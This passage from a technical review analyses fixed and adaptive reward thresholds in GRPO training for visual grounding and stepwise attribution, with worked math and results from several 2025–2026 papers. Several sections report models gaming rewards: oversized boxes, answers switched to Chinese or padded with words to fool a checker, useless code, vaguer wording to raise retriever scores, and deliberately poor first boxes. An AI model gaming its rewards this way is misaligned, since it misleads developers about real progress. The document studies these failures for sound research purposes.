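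When pass rates vary between questions, mixed groups are rarer than the formula predicts from the average. For example, if half the questions always pass and half always fail, the average is 50% but no group is mixed. In a GRPO run on math problems with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found no variation in reward on 59% of training steps, and the share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. If every problem had the same pass rate, that rate would have to be about 6% or 94% to produce the 59% figure, so a mixture of easy and hard problems is more likely.

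LAT may have begun reinforcement learning with few chains passing the threshold. After the supervised stage, its step score on single pages of papers was 13.0. If that is the percentage of chains in which every step reaches 0.3, at most 67% of groups of eight would have contained both passing and failing chains. If the threshold were 0.5 and only 2% of chains passed, the maximum would be 15%.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO across training checkpoints. The share of problems on which every rollout failed correlated with relative performance at −0.86. This doesn't prove that sparsity caused the poor performance, because a weaker model also fails more problems.

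### How hard each pass or failure pushes

The pass rate also determines the size of the update. If a fraction $q$ of the group passes, the mean reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the two possible advantages are

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

When one rollout in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. When seven pass, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) notes that a rare pass gets this large push even if it passed by luck. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model that is nearly always right learns little from its successes and gets a growing penalty for each remaining failure. A strict similarity cut-off therefore strongly reinforces the few chains that pass, including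 any that passed through lucky wording.

In LAT, the cut-off affects only part of the reward. If every rollout in a group gets the same step reward, that reward cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean, and the model still learns from the answer, the final box and the format. Suppose four rollouts have correct answers and formats, but only two have the right final box. If each gets a step reward of 0.5, the totals are 3.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if each got a step reward of 1.

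A similarity cut-off that no rollout reaches should give results close to training without the similarity check. Liu and colleagues treat their run without the step reward as equivalent to a cut-off of 0 or 1, although at either value the overlap limit and the outcome gate would still affect the reward. If a cut-off of 0.5 does worse than having no check, a lack of reward signal can't fully explain the result. Another possible cause is large updates from the rare rollouts that pass by luck.

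### Longer chains and the same cut-off

LAT requires every step to reach the cut-off. If each of $K$ steps passes independently with probability $s$, the chain passes with probability $s^K$. In the table, the first number in each cell is the chance that a chain passes, and the second is the share of groups of eight that contain both passing and failing chains.

| Chance that a step passes | One step | Three steps | Six steps |
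|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% / 57% | 73% / 92% | 53% / 99% |
| 60% | 60% / 98% | 22% / 86% | 5% / 32% |
| 40% | 40% / 98% | 6% / 41% | 0.4% / 3% |

A cut-off that is sensible for short reasoning can be nearly impossible for long reasoning to meet, because the chance of passing compounds over the steps. With a lenient cut-off, this compounding is harmless or even useful. If each step has a 90% chance of passing, six-step chains give more mixed groups than one-step chains, which nearly always pass. If a developer raises the cut-off and the chance per step falls to 60%, one-step chains still give plenty of signal, but two thirds of the groups with six-step chains give none.

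In practice, steps tend to pass or fail together, because a model that misreads a page is likely to misplace several boxes. If they always did, length would make no difference, so the table shows something close to the worst case. LAT's questions mostly need one piece of evidence, so the effect would matter more on questions that combine facts from several places. Scoring the average similarity instead of the lowest would make the cut-off less sensitive to length, but a few good citations could then make up for an irrelevant one.

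### OPERA's test of three cut-offs

In *OPERA*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect from a different kind of cut-off. Their system finds an object in a video from a description, which can include text, speech, other sounds or a picture. It picks one frame and draws a box around the object. A separate model, SAM2, then turns the box into an exact outline and follows the object through the video. They trained the part that draws the box using GRPO with groups of eight. The reward gives a weight of 0.8 to correct boxes and 0.2 to correct formatting. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a reference box reaches the cut-off.

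| Minimum IoU | Reward during training | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Reached about 0.75 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | Rose steadily from 0.48 to 0.80 | 53.3 |
| 0.7 | Stayed near 0.20 for the first 1,500 of 4,000 steps | 21.0 |

The segmentation score measures how well the final outlines match the object, on a 100-point scale. The untrained model scored 37.9, so training with either of the other cut-offs made the system worse. The comparison may understate the drop, because Ni and colleagues also report 37.9 for a version without their methods for choosing the frame and rewriting the description.

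With a cut-off of 0.7, the reward stayed almost exactly at the level given for correct formatting alone. Hardly any boxes passed, so the model had almost nothing to learn from except the format. With a cut-off of 0.3, Ni and colleagues found that the model drew oversized boxes. A box that contains the whole object can be 3.3 times as large as the object and still have an IoU of 0.3, compared with twice as large at 0.5. A looser box gets the same reward as a perfect one, but it is a poor starting point for SAM2. Mehrab and colleagues describe the same trade-off. With a loose cut-off, boxes that only shift around the target can keep nearly the full reward, and accuracy suffers later in training.

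Ni and colleagues call the result at 0.3 reward hacking, but this doesn't fully explain it. Any box that passes at 0.5 also passes at 0.3, so the policy trained at 0.5 would have earned at least 0.80 under the 0.3 threshold. The policy trained at 0.3 reached only about 0.75. It was worse even by its own reward, which suggests that training also went wrong in some other way.

Ni and colleagues' test of the reward weights raises a similar doubt. With the cut-off at 0.5, the score fell from 53.3 to 25.0 when they lowered the weight on correct boxes from 0.8 to 0.4. But if all eight outputs have the right format, they all get the same format reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on the boxes. The weight should therefore matter only in groups where the format varies. They report only one result for each setting, so the 32-point range may partly reflect unstable training,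 and the order of the three cut-offs is more believable than the size of the gaps between them.

A cut-off can also make almost no difference. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) uses one in a reward meant to keep a model's box consistent with its reasoning. After 400 updates, the model placed 67.6% of boxes correctly on one test and 62.4% on another with a cut-off of 0.1, compared with 67.4% and 62.2% with a cut-off of 0.5. That cut-off affects one part of a larger reward, while OPERA's controls 80% of the total. LAT's similarity cut-off controls half a point out of four, so a result as extreme as OPERA's would be surprising there.

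OPERA's test is also only indirect evidence about LAT. It concerns the overlap between a final box and a known correct box, where an IoU of 0.5 has the same geometric meaning for every object. LAT's threshold of 0.3 applies to the similarity between a sentence and a region, which has no such fixed meaning, and most steps have no reference box.

### False passes and false failures

A similarity cut-off is an imperfect test of whether evidence is good, so some bad evidence passes and some good evidence fails. Raising the cut-off lets less bad evidence through but rejects more good evidence.

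Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect GRPO. Suppose good rollouts pass at a rate $t$ and bad ones at a rate $f$. The difference between their average rewards is

$$J = t - f$$

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average advantages of good and bad rollouts differ by $J/\sigma$. If $J$ is positive, training makes good rollouts more common. If $J$ is zero, training doesn't consistently favor either kind, and if $J$ is negative, bad rollouts come to dominate.

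In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to write Python programs while the results of the correctness check were randomly flipped. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| False passes | False failures | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
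| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model still learned when the check rejected 70% of correct programs. At the same $J$, false passes did more harm than false failures, though only by 1.4 points.

LAT's all-steps rule changes which similarity cut-off gives the best $J$. The table below gives invented shares of good and bad steps that pass each cut-off. The last three columns compare a chain of good steps with a chain that has one bad step.

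| Cut-off | Good steps that pass | Bad steps that pass | $J$, one step | $J$, three steps | $J$, six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |

The strict and lenient cut-offs are about equally informative for a single step, but the strict one is nearly useless for three steps, because even a perfect chain passes only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. False failures are fairly harmless in Rad and colleagues' experiment, but requiring every step to pass compounds them and makes rewards sparse. The same calculation for LAT would require knowing how often bad steps pass, which Liu and colleagues didn't measure.

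Even rare false failures can create a misleading signal. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) considers eight correct rollouts. An accurate check would pass them all, and GRPO would make no change. If the check wrongly fails each rollout 5% of the time, the group looks mixed 34% of the time. When it fails one of the eight, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35 (these figures use the sample standard deviation; the population standard deviation would give −2.65 and +0.38). Random errors hit every good rollout equally often, so they add noise without pushing the policy in any particular direction.

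Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that, with unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the reference model, random errors slow training but leave the final result unchanged as long as $J$ is positive. GRPO normally includes that penalty, and with it their equations give a lower final accuracy when $J$ is smaller. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty reward checks in *Checking the Checkers*. They describe an experiment with the penalty and a fixed amount of training in which random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

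### Errors the policy can learn

A retriever always gives the same sentence and region the same score, so its errors aren't random, and the policy can learn which kinds of bad evidence pass. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this predictability matters more than how often a check is wrong. Random errors mostly slow learning, but false passes that the policy can learn to trigger may halt progress or destroy the model's ability, even if they are rare at first.

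Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested a cut-off of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and had the check accept wrong answers within a fixed relative error of the right one. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers were close enough to pass. Almost every rollout then got the full reward, so the models stopped improving well short of the accuracy they reached with an exact check.

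The researchers then made the rule stricter by accepting only errors on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the models did worse, especially the larger one. They suggest that a one-sided rule teaches the model to aim consistently too high or too low. Choosing between the rules by their false-pass rates before training would have meant picking the worse one. Overlap cut-offs may create a similar bias if a policy can pass more easily with oversized boxes than with undersized ones, as happened in OPERA.

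False failures that depend on style had a milder effect. In one test, the check rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both got better at arithmetic after a delay. With a strict similarity cut-off, a model might likewise learn to reword its steps to get a higher score from the retriever, without choosing better regions.

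Egashira and colleagues also used an exact check on some training steps, and one every ten steps was enough to get past most of the plateau. When the faulty check rewarded any answer containing the word "python", which led a model to write useless code, they needed an exact check every second step to prevent collapse. LAT's reward for the final box is a partial safeguard of this kind, but the intermediate boxes have none.

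The best cut-off may also change during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a check without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, which were presumably more convincing. The study didn't involve reinforcement learning, so it gives only indirect support, but it's a reason to doubt a cut-off that developers choose once from a few hundred corrected examples and never check against the trained model's output.

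Researchers don't agree on how to balance the two errors. Gupta and Joshi found that some advise developers to avoid false passes above all, while others advise them to maximize $J$. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family and most used math problems. For attribution, false passes seem more dangerous because a policy can learn to produce them. That is a reason to set a strict cut-off, although the all-steps rule is a reason to set a lenient one.

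### The same similarity for tables, figures and text

A similarity of 0.3 probably means different things for different kinds of evidence, but a single cut-off treats them all alike. A cropped paragraph may contain nearly the same words as the step that cites it, so the match should score high. A slice of a pie chart may contain only a label and a number, which the retriever has to match to a full sentence about disease in Latin America. In a large table, the dozens of cells around the right one can weaken the match, depending on how LAT combines the retriever's vectors.

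A step's wording also affects how closely it matches its source. "The table lists hourly rates by role" describes a whole table and should match it well. "The Programmer costs $147" refers to one cell, so it may match the table less closely even though it is more useful. A policy could therefore raise the similarity of its steps by making them vaguer.

A single similarity cut-off can fail for a mix of text and charts even when similarity perfectly separates correct evidence from wrong evidence within each type. Suppose correct text regions score between 0.5 and 0.7 and wrong ones between 0.35 and 0.5, while correct charts score between 0.2 and 0.4 and wrong ones between 0.1 and 0.2. A cut-off of 0.3 accepts all the wrong text and rejects many of the correct charts. Raising it to 0.5 rejects the wrong text but also rejects every chart. Lowering it to 0.2 separates correct charts from wrong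 ones but still accepts all the wrong text.

The effect on training depends on whether the rollouts for a question cite the same kind of evidence. If they all cite text and pass, or all cite charts and fail, the similarity check provides no training signal for GRPO. If some cite a chart and others cite its caption, training favors the caption because it scores higher, even when only the chart shows the number. In the streptococcal example, a model could learn to cite the caption instead of narrowing its citation to the slice for Latin America.

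LAT's results suggest that the same cut-off may be harsher on some documents than on others. On single pages, the trained model placed final boxes about equally well on Wikipedia and on papers, but its step score was 64.6 on Wikipedia and 35.5 on papers. Differences in answer accuracy probably don't explain this gap, because the version without the outcome gate reached high step scores even where most of its answers were wrong. The intermediate steps may be much worse on papers, or good steps there may get lower similarities. Longer chains on papers could also contribute.

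Liu and colleagues' similarity ranges for each type of answer could help decide between these explanations, but they cover only good pairs. A developer would also need the scores of plausible wrong regions, such as a neighboring table or the same kind of chart on a distractor page. If the good and bad ranges overlap within a single type of evidence, no cut-off can separate them, and the retriever needs to improve.

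## Can the threshold adapt to how well the model is doing?

LAT's cut-offs stay the same throughout training, although the model improves a great deal. A developer could instead raise a cut-off on a schedule, raise it whenever the model does well enough, or replace it with a continuous reward. The published comparisons of these options come from tasks in which a model locates one or more targets in an image and people have labeled the correct positions, but LAT's intermediate steps have no such labels.

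### V-Triune's timetable

In *One RL to See Them All*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models on eight visual tasks at once with a method called V-Triune. For tasks that involve boxes, the reward is the IoU if it reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The cut-off is 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 for the rest. These cut-offs are strict. If the correct box is 400 units wide, a predicted box of the same size can be up to 32 units too far to one side at 0.85, but only 2 units at 0.99.

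The researchers compared the timetable with fixed cut-offs on images with several objects. With a fixed cut-off of 0.50, the model learned quickly and then got worse, because late in training it kept shifting among loose boxes that all earned similar rewards. With 0.99 it learned slowly, since few early boxes passed. The timetable gave the best balance. A gentler timetable that ended at 0.85 levelled off too soon, and one that began at 0.90 slowed early learning. The evidence is a set of training curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

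A timetable depends only on how much training has passed. If the model learns more slowly than the developer expected, the cut-off rises anyway.

### MedLoc-R1's sliding window

*MedLoc-R1* makes the cut-off depend on recent results. The model receives a medical image and a request, such as "find the heel bone in this X-ray", then writes its reasoning and gives a bounding box. The reward is 1 if the IoU reaches the current cut-off $\tau_k$ and 0 otherwise. The cut-off starts at 0.3, can rise to 0.8 and never falls.

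To decide when to raise it, the method keeps the results of the last $N = 30$ training steps, with $G = 8$ boxes per step. It calculates three statistics from this sliding window:

$$\bar{r}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} p_t, \qquad \sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\left(p_t - \bar{r}_k\right)^2}, \qquad \bar{m}_k = \frac{1}{NG}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \mathrm{IoU}_{i,t} - \tau_k$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of boxes at step $t$ that reach the cut-off. The mean reward $\bar{r}_k$ is therefore the recent pass rate, $\sigma_k$ measures how much the pass rate varies between steps, and the margin $\bar{m}_k$ is the distance from the cut-off to the average IoU. The cut-off rises only if all three conditions hold:

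$$\bar{r}_k \ge P, \qquad \sigma_k \le S, \qquad \bar{m}_k \ge 0.10$$

The limits $P$ and $S$ and the size of the increase depend on the current cut-off.

| Current cut-off | Increase | Minimum pass rate $P$ | Maximum variation $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 and above | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text puts the first boundary at 0.55, but the cut-off moves through 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 either way. The last row has no effect because 0.80 is the maximum.

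The variation limit is stricter than it looks. If each step uses one image and the model gets either all eight boxes right or all eight wrong, a pass rate of 80% gives a variation of 0.40, which is twice the limit. The cut-off can't rise until the pass rate reaches about 96%.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the cut-off is 0.45 and 199 of the 240 boxes in the window reach it. The pass rate is 0.83, above the required 0.80. If the average IoU is 0.58, its margin over the cut-off is 0.13. If the variation is also 0.17, all three conditions hold and the cut-off rises to 0.60. With an average IoU of 0.53, the margin would be only 0.08 and the cut-off would stay at 0.45 despite the high pass rate.

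After the cut-off rises, the method discards the 15 oldest steps, keeps the 15 most recent and fills the rest of the window with new ones, so that results from a weaker version of the model don't count for too long. If only half of the 240 boxes reach 0.60, the pass rate drops from 83% to 50% and the margin becomes −0.02. The average IoU must now reach 0.70 before the cut-off can rise again.

The formula scores the retained boxes against the new cut-off. If the code kept their old rewards instead, only 67% of the 15 new steps would need to pass to bring the average to the required 75%.

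### Skin, heel and thyroid images

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on photographs of skin lesions, X-rays of heels and ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of test boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, then the percentage with at least 0.8. The figures for trained models are averages over three random seeds.

| Training | Skin | Heel | Thyroid |
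|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 3.4 | 13.6 / 1.6 | 9.7 / 1.3 |
| Fixed cut-off of 0.5 | 64.7 / 18.6 | 66.8 / 4.2 | 43.0 / 10.9 |
| Raw overlap, no cut-off | 92.9 / 69.3 | 74.2 / 11.5 | 57.2 / 21.9 |
| V-Triune-style timetable | 88.9 / 64.4 | 67.6 / 25.1 | 43.5 / 15.6 |
| MedLoc-R1 | 94.5 / 76.0 | 94.2 / 47.4 | 66.2 / 29.6 |
| Supervised training only | 90.3 / 74.2 | 92.0 / 45.2 | 62.4 / 28.7 |

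MedLoc-R1 clearly beats the other three reinforcement learning rewards, especially on heels. Its lead over plain supervised training is much less certain. On heels at 0.8, the two differ by 2.2 points, while the standard deviations across seeds are 2.7 and 3.4. The paper's significance tests compare MedLoc-R1 only with the other three rewards, not with supervised training. The researchers argue that reasoning matters in a clinic and that the supervised model gives only a box, but they show examples of MedLoc-R1's reasoning without scoring its quality.

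Raw overlap does surprisingly well for a reward with no threshold to set. It beats the fixed cut-off in all six comparisons and the timetable in five, all except strict accuracy on heels. The timetable may be at a disadvantage. The researchers built their own version and say they tuned it, but they don't list its cut-offs, and V-Triune's original values would be far too strict for blurred lesions.

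The thyroid results raise a doubt about why MedLoc-R1 works. Its cut-off can't rise above 0.45 until 80% of recent boxes reach that level, yet on test images only 66% of the trained model's boxes reach 0.5. Unless the model did much better on its training images, the cut-off probably stayed at 0.45, below the fixed cut-off it was compared with. The improvement on this dataset would then come more from starting with a lenient cut-off than from tightening it later.

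The method works with other models. With a 7-billion-parameter version, strict accuracy on heels rose to 57.8%, and with InternVL-2.5-4B, a model from a different family, it rose from 1.0% to 45.2%.

### Sixteen constants instead of one

A fixed cut-off needs one constant, and V-Triune's timetable needs five (three cut-offs and two switching times). MedLoc-R1 needs 16: the starting and final cut-offs, the length of the window, the share of it to discard, the margin, two stage boundaries, and three values each for the increase, the pass rate and the variation. Two simpler versions shrink the increase smoothly from a single initial value. They scored at most about 4 points lower than the full method at an IoU of 0.5, but one scored 20 points lower on skin lesions at 0.8.

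The next table shows how changing the rule affected results on skin lesions at an IoU of 0.5. The last three rows keep the same limits and the same increase at every stage.

| Rule | Correct boxes (%) |
|---|---|
| Full rule | 95.0 |
| No margin check | 90.9 |
| No variation check | 89.7 |
| No pass-rate check | 82.3 |
| Cautious: +0.05 at an 80% pass rate | 87.9 |
| Moderate: +0.10 at a 70% pass rate | 83.9 |
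| Aggressive: +0.15 at a 60% pass rate | 71.5 |

Every altered version scored below the 92.9% achieved with raw overlap on the same images, so an adaptive cut-off with badly chosen constants can be worse than no cut-off.

The exact sizes of these drops are somewhat doubtful. In one test, the cut-off always rose by 0.25, from 0.30 to 0.55 and then to 0.80, and the model scored 77.1%. In another, the cut-off rose by 0.25 when it was below 0.60 and by 0.20 when it was above. This produces the same three cut-offs, but the model scored 93.1%. Either some other setting differed or results vary far more between runs than the main table suggests.

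*One RL to See Them All* also describes an adaptive cut-off, which showed no clear advantage over the timetable. It started at 0.5, then rose one step after each batch in which the share of passing boxes exceeded a target and dropped one step after each batch that fell short. With a target of 90%, the cut-off stuck at around 0.85. With targets of 70% or less, it reached 0.99 too early and training became unstable. This is puzzling, because the rule should have lowered the cut-off whenever too few boxes passed. The researchers concluded that adaptation had only moved the problem to the choice of target. But their rule isn't a fair test of MedLoc-R1's rule, because it reacted to single batches and had neither a margin check nor a limit on variation.

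An adaptive schedule still has constants to set by hand, but it can be worthwhile if they carry over to other tasks more easily than a fixed threshold does. An IoU of 0.5 is easy to reach on skin lesions and hard on thyroid nodules, whereas a pass rate of 80% gives GRPO about the same mix of passes and failures on both. MedLoc-R1 used nearly the same constants for all three of its datasets, and on each dataset, four patterns of threshold increases gave results within about 2 points of each other. This is some evidence that the constants carry over, at least between tasks where the correct box is known.

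A model is unlikely to keep its own target low here by performing badly. All rollouts on a question face the same cut-off, so a rollout with a worse box can only lose reward relative to the others. Mehrab and colleagues' model, by contrast, drew poor first boxes to make its corrections look better.

### Continuous scores and contrast within a group

MedLoc-R1 attributes raw overlap's weaker results to boxes predicted early in training, whose nearly equal scores give GRPO too little contrast. But GRPO divides by the scores' standard deviation, so nearly equal scores don't by themselves make the updates small.

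The contrast between boxes is weak when another part of the reward varies more. Suppose four early boxes have IoUs of 0.030, 0.028, 0.027 and 0.025, and the reward adds 1 for correct formatting. If only the last output gets the format wrong, the advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.57 and −1.73. One bad box has a similar effect. IoUs of 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20 give +0.69, +0.58, +0.46 and −1.73, so training reinforces the best box only slightly more than the third best. A cut-off of 0.6 would give +1, +1, −1 and −1. The developer can choose where the contrast falls, but boxes on the same side of the cut-off get the same reward.

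Other studies favour continuous scores. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G2*, trained a model to find buttons and icons in screenshots. The usual reward is 1 if the predicted centre lies inside the element and 0 otherwise. Part of theirs falls off smoothly with the distance from the true centre:

$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{d_y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right)$$

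The tolerances $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are half the element's width and height. On a button 100 units wide, a prediction 51 units to the right of the centre just misses but earns 0.59 instead of 0. A second part of the reward compares the size and position of the boxes. Tang and colleagues report better results with this reward than with yes-or-no rewards. Their headline gain, 24.7% over a much larger model on a hard benchmark, also reflects differences in the model and data.

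For scores that aren't based on geometry, the evidence instead favors a yes-or-no reward. *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation* (2026) compares a yes-or-no reward for distinguishing the target object with two continuous rewards that use the difference between two scores. The continuous rewards raised the validation score by 0.4 and 1.7 points, and the yes-or-no reward raised it by more. The researchers attribute this to numerical noise and shifts of scale in the continuous scores.

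*What Broke & Why* (2026) suggests that the difference comes from how easily a model can game each reward. A graded overlap reward is hard to game because a model can raise its overlap with the true box only by locating the object better. If a continuous score merely tends to accompany good answers, a model may be able to raise it without improving its answers.

A developer can also combine a graded reward with a threshold. *EGM* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the IoU with a reward of 1 for an IoU above 0.5. A box at 0.49 gets 0.245 and a box at 0.51 gets 0.755, but improvements on either side of the cut-off still raise the reward. Reinforcement learning with this reward added 2.6 to 4.0 points after supervised training. The researchers didn't test other mixtures. They also selected the training examples so that half were ones the model had failed but a larger model had solved.

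Choosing or ordering the examples is another way to match difficulty to the model's skill. *Start Small, Think Big* (Yan, Chen and Zou, 2026) sorts examples by the length of the reasoning a model writes for them and trains on the shortest first. Its reward uses generalized IoU, which is ordinary IoU minus the share of the smallest enclosing box that neither box covers. For two boxes 100 units wide, side by side, generalized IoU is −0.33 with a gap of 100 units and −0.8 with a gap of 800. Ordinary IoU is zero in both cases, so it can't reward a near miss. The method scored up to 12.5 points higher than an earlier reinforcement learning method.

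After thorough supervised training, the choice of reward may hardly matter. In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 150,000 worked examples of locating findings in series of medical images. GRPO with a continuous IoU reward then raised the average IoU only from 75.0 to 75.3, and in three further runs on a development set the gain averaged 0.06 points. A threshold-aware reward gained 0.36 points, which was within the margin of error. The model still had room to improve. On a set of hard questions, 68% of individual attempts reached an IoU of 0.5, while at least one of eight attempts did so on 84% of the questions. Dukre and colleagues suggest weak contrast within groups as one possible cause of the small gains. LAT's supervised stage used only a few hundred chains, so it left much more room for reinforcement learning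 to improve the model.

### What stepwise attribution would require

We found adaptive overlap thresholds only in tasks with a known reference box, and none used with LAT or another stepwise attribution reward, though such work may exist.

An adaptive threshold would be easiest to try in LAT's reward for the final box, which already compares an IoU with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The target would have to be modest, because human annotators of document pages in ViDoRe V3 reached an IoU of only about 0.5 with one another. A cut-off of 0.8 might mostly teach the model one annotator's habits.

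Adapting the threshold is harder for the intermediate steps because they have no reference boxes, only similarity scores from a retriever. In MedLoc-R1, a rising pass rate means that the predicted boxes are getting closer to the reference boxes. In LAT, it could also mean that the model has learned to word its steps in ways that the retriever scores highly. The rule would still raise the cut-off, which would reward such wording even more.

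LAT's results show how this could go wrong. If its step score is the percentage of chains that pass at 0.3, the fully trained model scored between 35.5% and 71.8% on the four tests, always below the 80% that MedLoc-R1 requires. The only run in Liu and colleagues' tests to exceed 80% was the one without the outcome gate, on the three-page Wikipedia questions where its answer accuracy collapsed. A rule based only on pass rates would have raised the cut-off for the model that was gaming the reward but not for the sound ones.

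A developer could guard against this by making each increase depend on something the retriever doesn't affect. For example, the cut-off might rise only if the model also places more boxes correctly on a few hundred hand-corrected chains that it never trains on. This would require some labelling and add another constant.

The pass rate also depends on chain length. Under LAT's all-steps rule, if steps pass independently, an 80% pass rate requires 93% of steps to pass in three-step chains and 96% in six-step chains. A model could appear ready for a stricter cut-off only because it had started writing shorter chains. Tracking the pass rate of single steps would avoid this.

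The similarity scale can also drift, because the boxes and sentences that the retriever compares change as the policy learns. Smaller crops may get lower scores even when they are better evidence. Separate windows for text, tables and charts would help with differences between types of evidence, but rare types would fill their windows slowly. If one question in ten involved a chart, it would take about 300 questions to fill a window with 30 chart questions.

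It's also unclear where the cut-off should stop rising. A higher IoU always means a closer match to the reference box, but beyond some point a higher similarity may only mean that the step repeats the words on the page. Liu and colleagues got worse boxes with a similarity cut-off of 0.5 than with 0.3. Raising the cut-off gradually to 0.5 might fix the lack of early reward, but 0.5 might still be a poor final value. A continuous similarity reward wouldn't need a stopping point, but it would reward that repetition without limit. Quote-and-retrieve avoids cut-offs by multiplying judge scores, which requires a judge call for each rollout.

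Finally, a moving threshold makes training harder to monitor. In the worked example, the average reward fell from 0.83 to 0.50 without any change in the boxes. On a chart of LAT's total reward, such a drop would look the same as one caused by worse answers or worse final boxes. Two runs whose thresholds rose at different times can't be compared by their rewards. V-Triune's developers logged the IoU results at a fixed threshold alongside the changing reward, and a developer of LAT could do the same with similarity. That measure would still come from the retriever, though, so it would show whether similarity had risen but not whether the evidence had improved.

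## Can confidence take the place of a fixed threshold?

Liu and colleagues suggest that "confidence-aware scaling" might improve on LAT's hand-set thresholds, but they neither define the term nor test the idea. It could mean the scorer's confidence that a region supports a step, or the policy's confidence in the step it has just written. Training directly changes the policy's confidence, while a separate scorer can stay fixed. In PDCR, Yoon and colleagues reward a third quantity, the increase in the probability of the correct answer.

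### SpatialCORE's two kinds of confidence

Sultan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialCORE*, use both kinds in one reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about pictures, such as where a lamp is relative to a girl. The model draws boxes around the relevant objects as it reasons. Before training, the researchers ran an object detector, Grounding DINO, to produce reference boxes, each with a detection score $v$ between 0 and 1. The quality $m$ of a match between a predicted box and a reference box, and the weight $\omega$ it receives, are

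$$m = \left[0.8\,\max(0, \mathrm{IoU} - \tau) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Sim}\right] v, \qquad \omega = 0.1 + 0.9\,(1 - H)$$

Sim is the similarity of the two boxes' labels. $H$ is the policy's average entropy, or uncertainty, over the digits of the box's coordinates. It is 0 when the policy gives all the probability to one digit at every position and 1 when it gives all digits equal probability. If $m$ is 0.5, the box contributes 0.41 when $H$ is 0.2 and 0.14 when $H$ is 0.8. A second term, which doesn't depend on $H$, rewards the model for finding all the reference objects. A rollout with a wrong answer keeps 30% of the reward for its boxes.

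On one part of the OmniSpatial benchmark, the full method answered 56.3% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 52.3% without the policy's confidence and to 53.3% without the detector's. The percentages imply a test of 300 questions, so the drops are 12 and 9 questions and could easily be due to chance.

The change in the policy's confidence is more convincing. Before training, the boxes it was less certain about tended to be slightly better, with a correlation of +0.38 between uncertainty and IoU. After training, the correlation was −0.42. The average IoU was 77% for the most confident quarter of boxes and 36% for the least confident. However, the reference boxes came from the detector that also supplied the reward, so this isn't an independent check.

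### Weighting by the probability of support

A developer could replace LAT's similarity cut-off with an estimate of how likely the region is to support the step. This requires labeled pairs of steps and regions, both good and bad. One common way to turn a similarity $s$ into a probability is to fit a curve to them:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

Suppose the fit gives $a = 20$ and $b = -6$. Similarities of 0.29 and 0.31 then receive rewards of 0.45 and 0.55, whereas LAT's cut-off gives them 0 and 1. A similarity of 0.05 receives less than 0.01, so the reward also distinguishes evidence that falls just below the cut-off from irrelevant evidence.

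The smoother reward doesn't necessarily produce smoother updates, because GRPO still magnifies small differences when nothing else in the reward varies. It helps when another part of the reward also varies, because a near miss then counts much less than a wrong answer.

No published study appears to have tested calibrated weighting in a stepwise attribution reward. SpatialCORE comes close by multiplying the reward by the detector's score, but that score isn't a calibrated probability. When Sultan and colleagues checked 262 reference boxes by hand, 95.8% were right, including every box scoring at least 0.70. If the score were calibrated, about three in ten boxes scored 0.70 would be wrong. The researchers also discarded boxes that scored below 0.3, so the method still uses a hand-set cut-off.

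Calibration on one kind of data may fail on another. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested a separate model that predicts whether a policy's answer is right. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, was 0.72 on math problems like those it had trained on but 0.51 on other subjects, no better than guessing. Similarly, a curve fitted to LAT's early outputs could lose accuracy as the policy's writing changes.

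### A cut-off for each type of evidence

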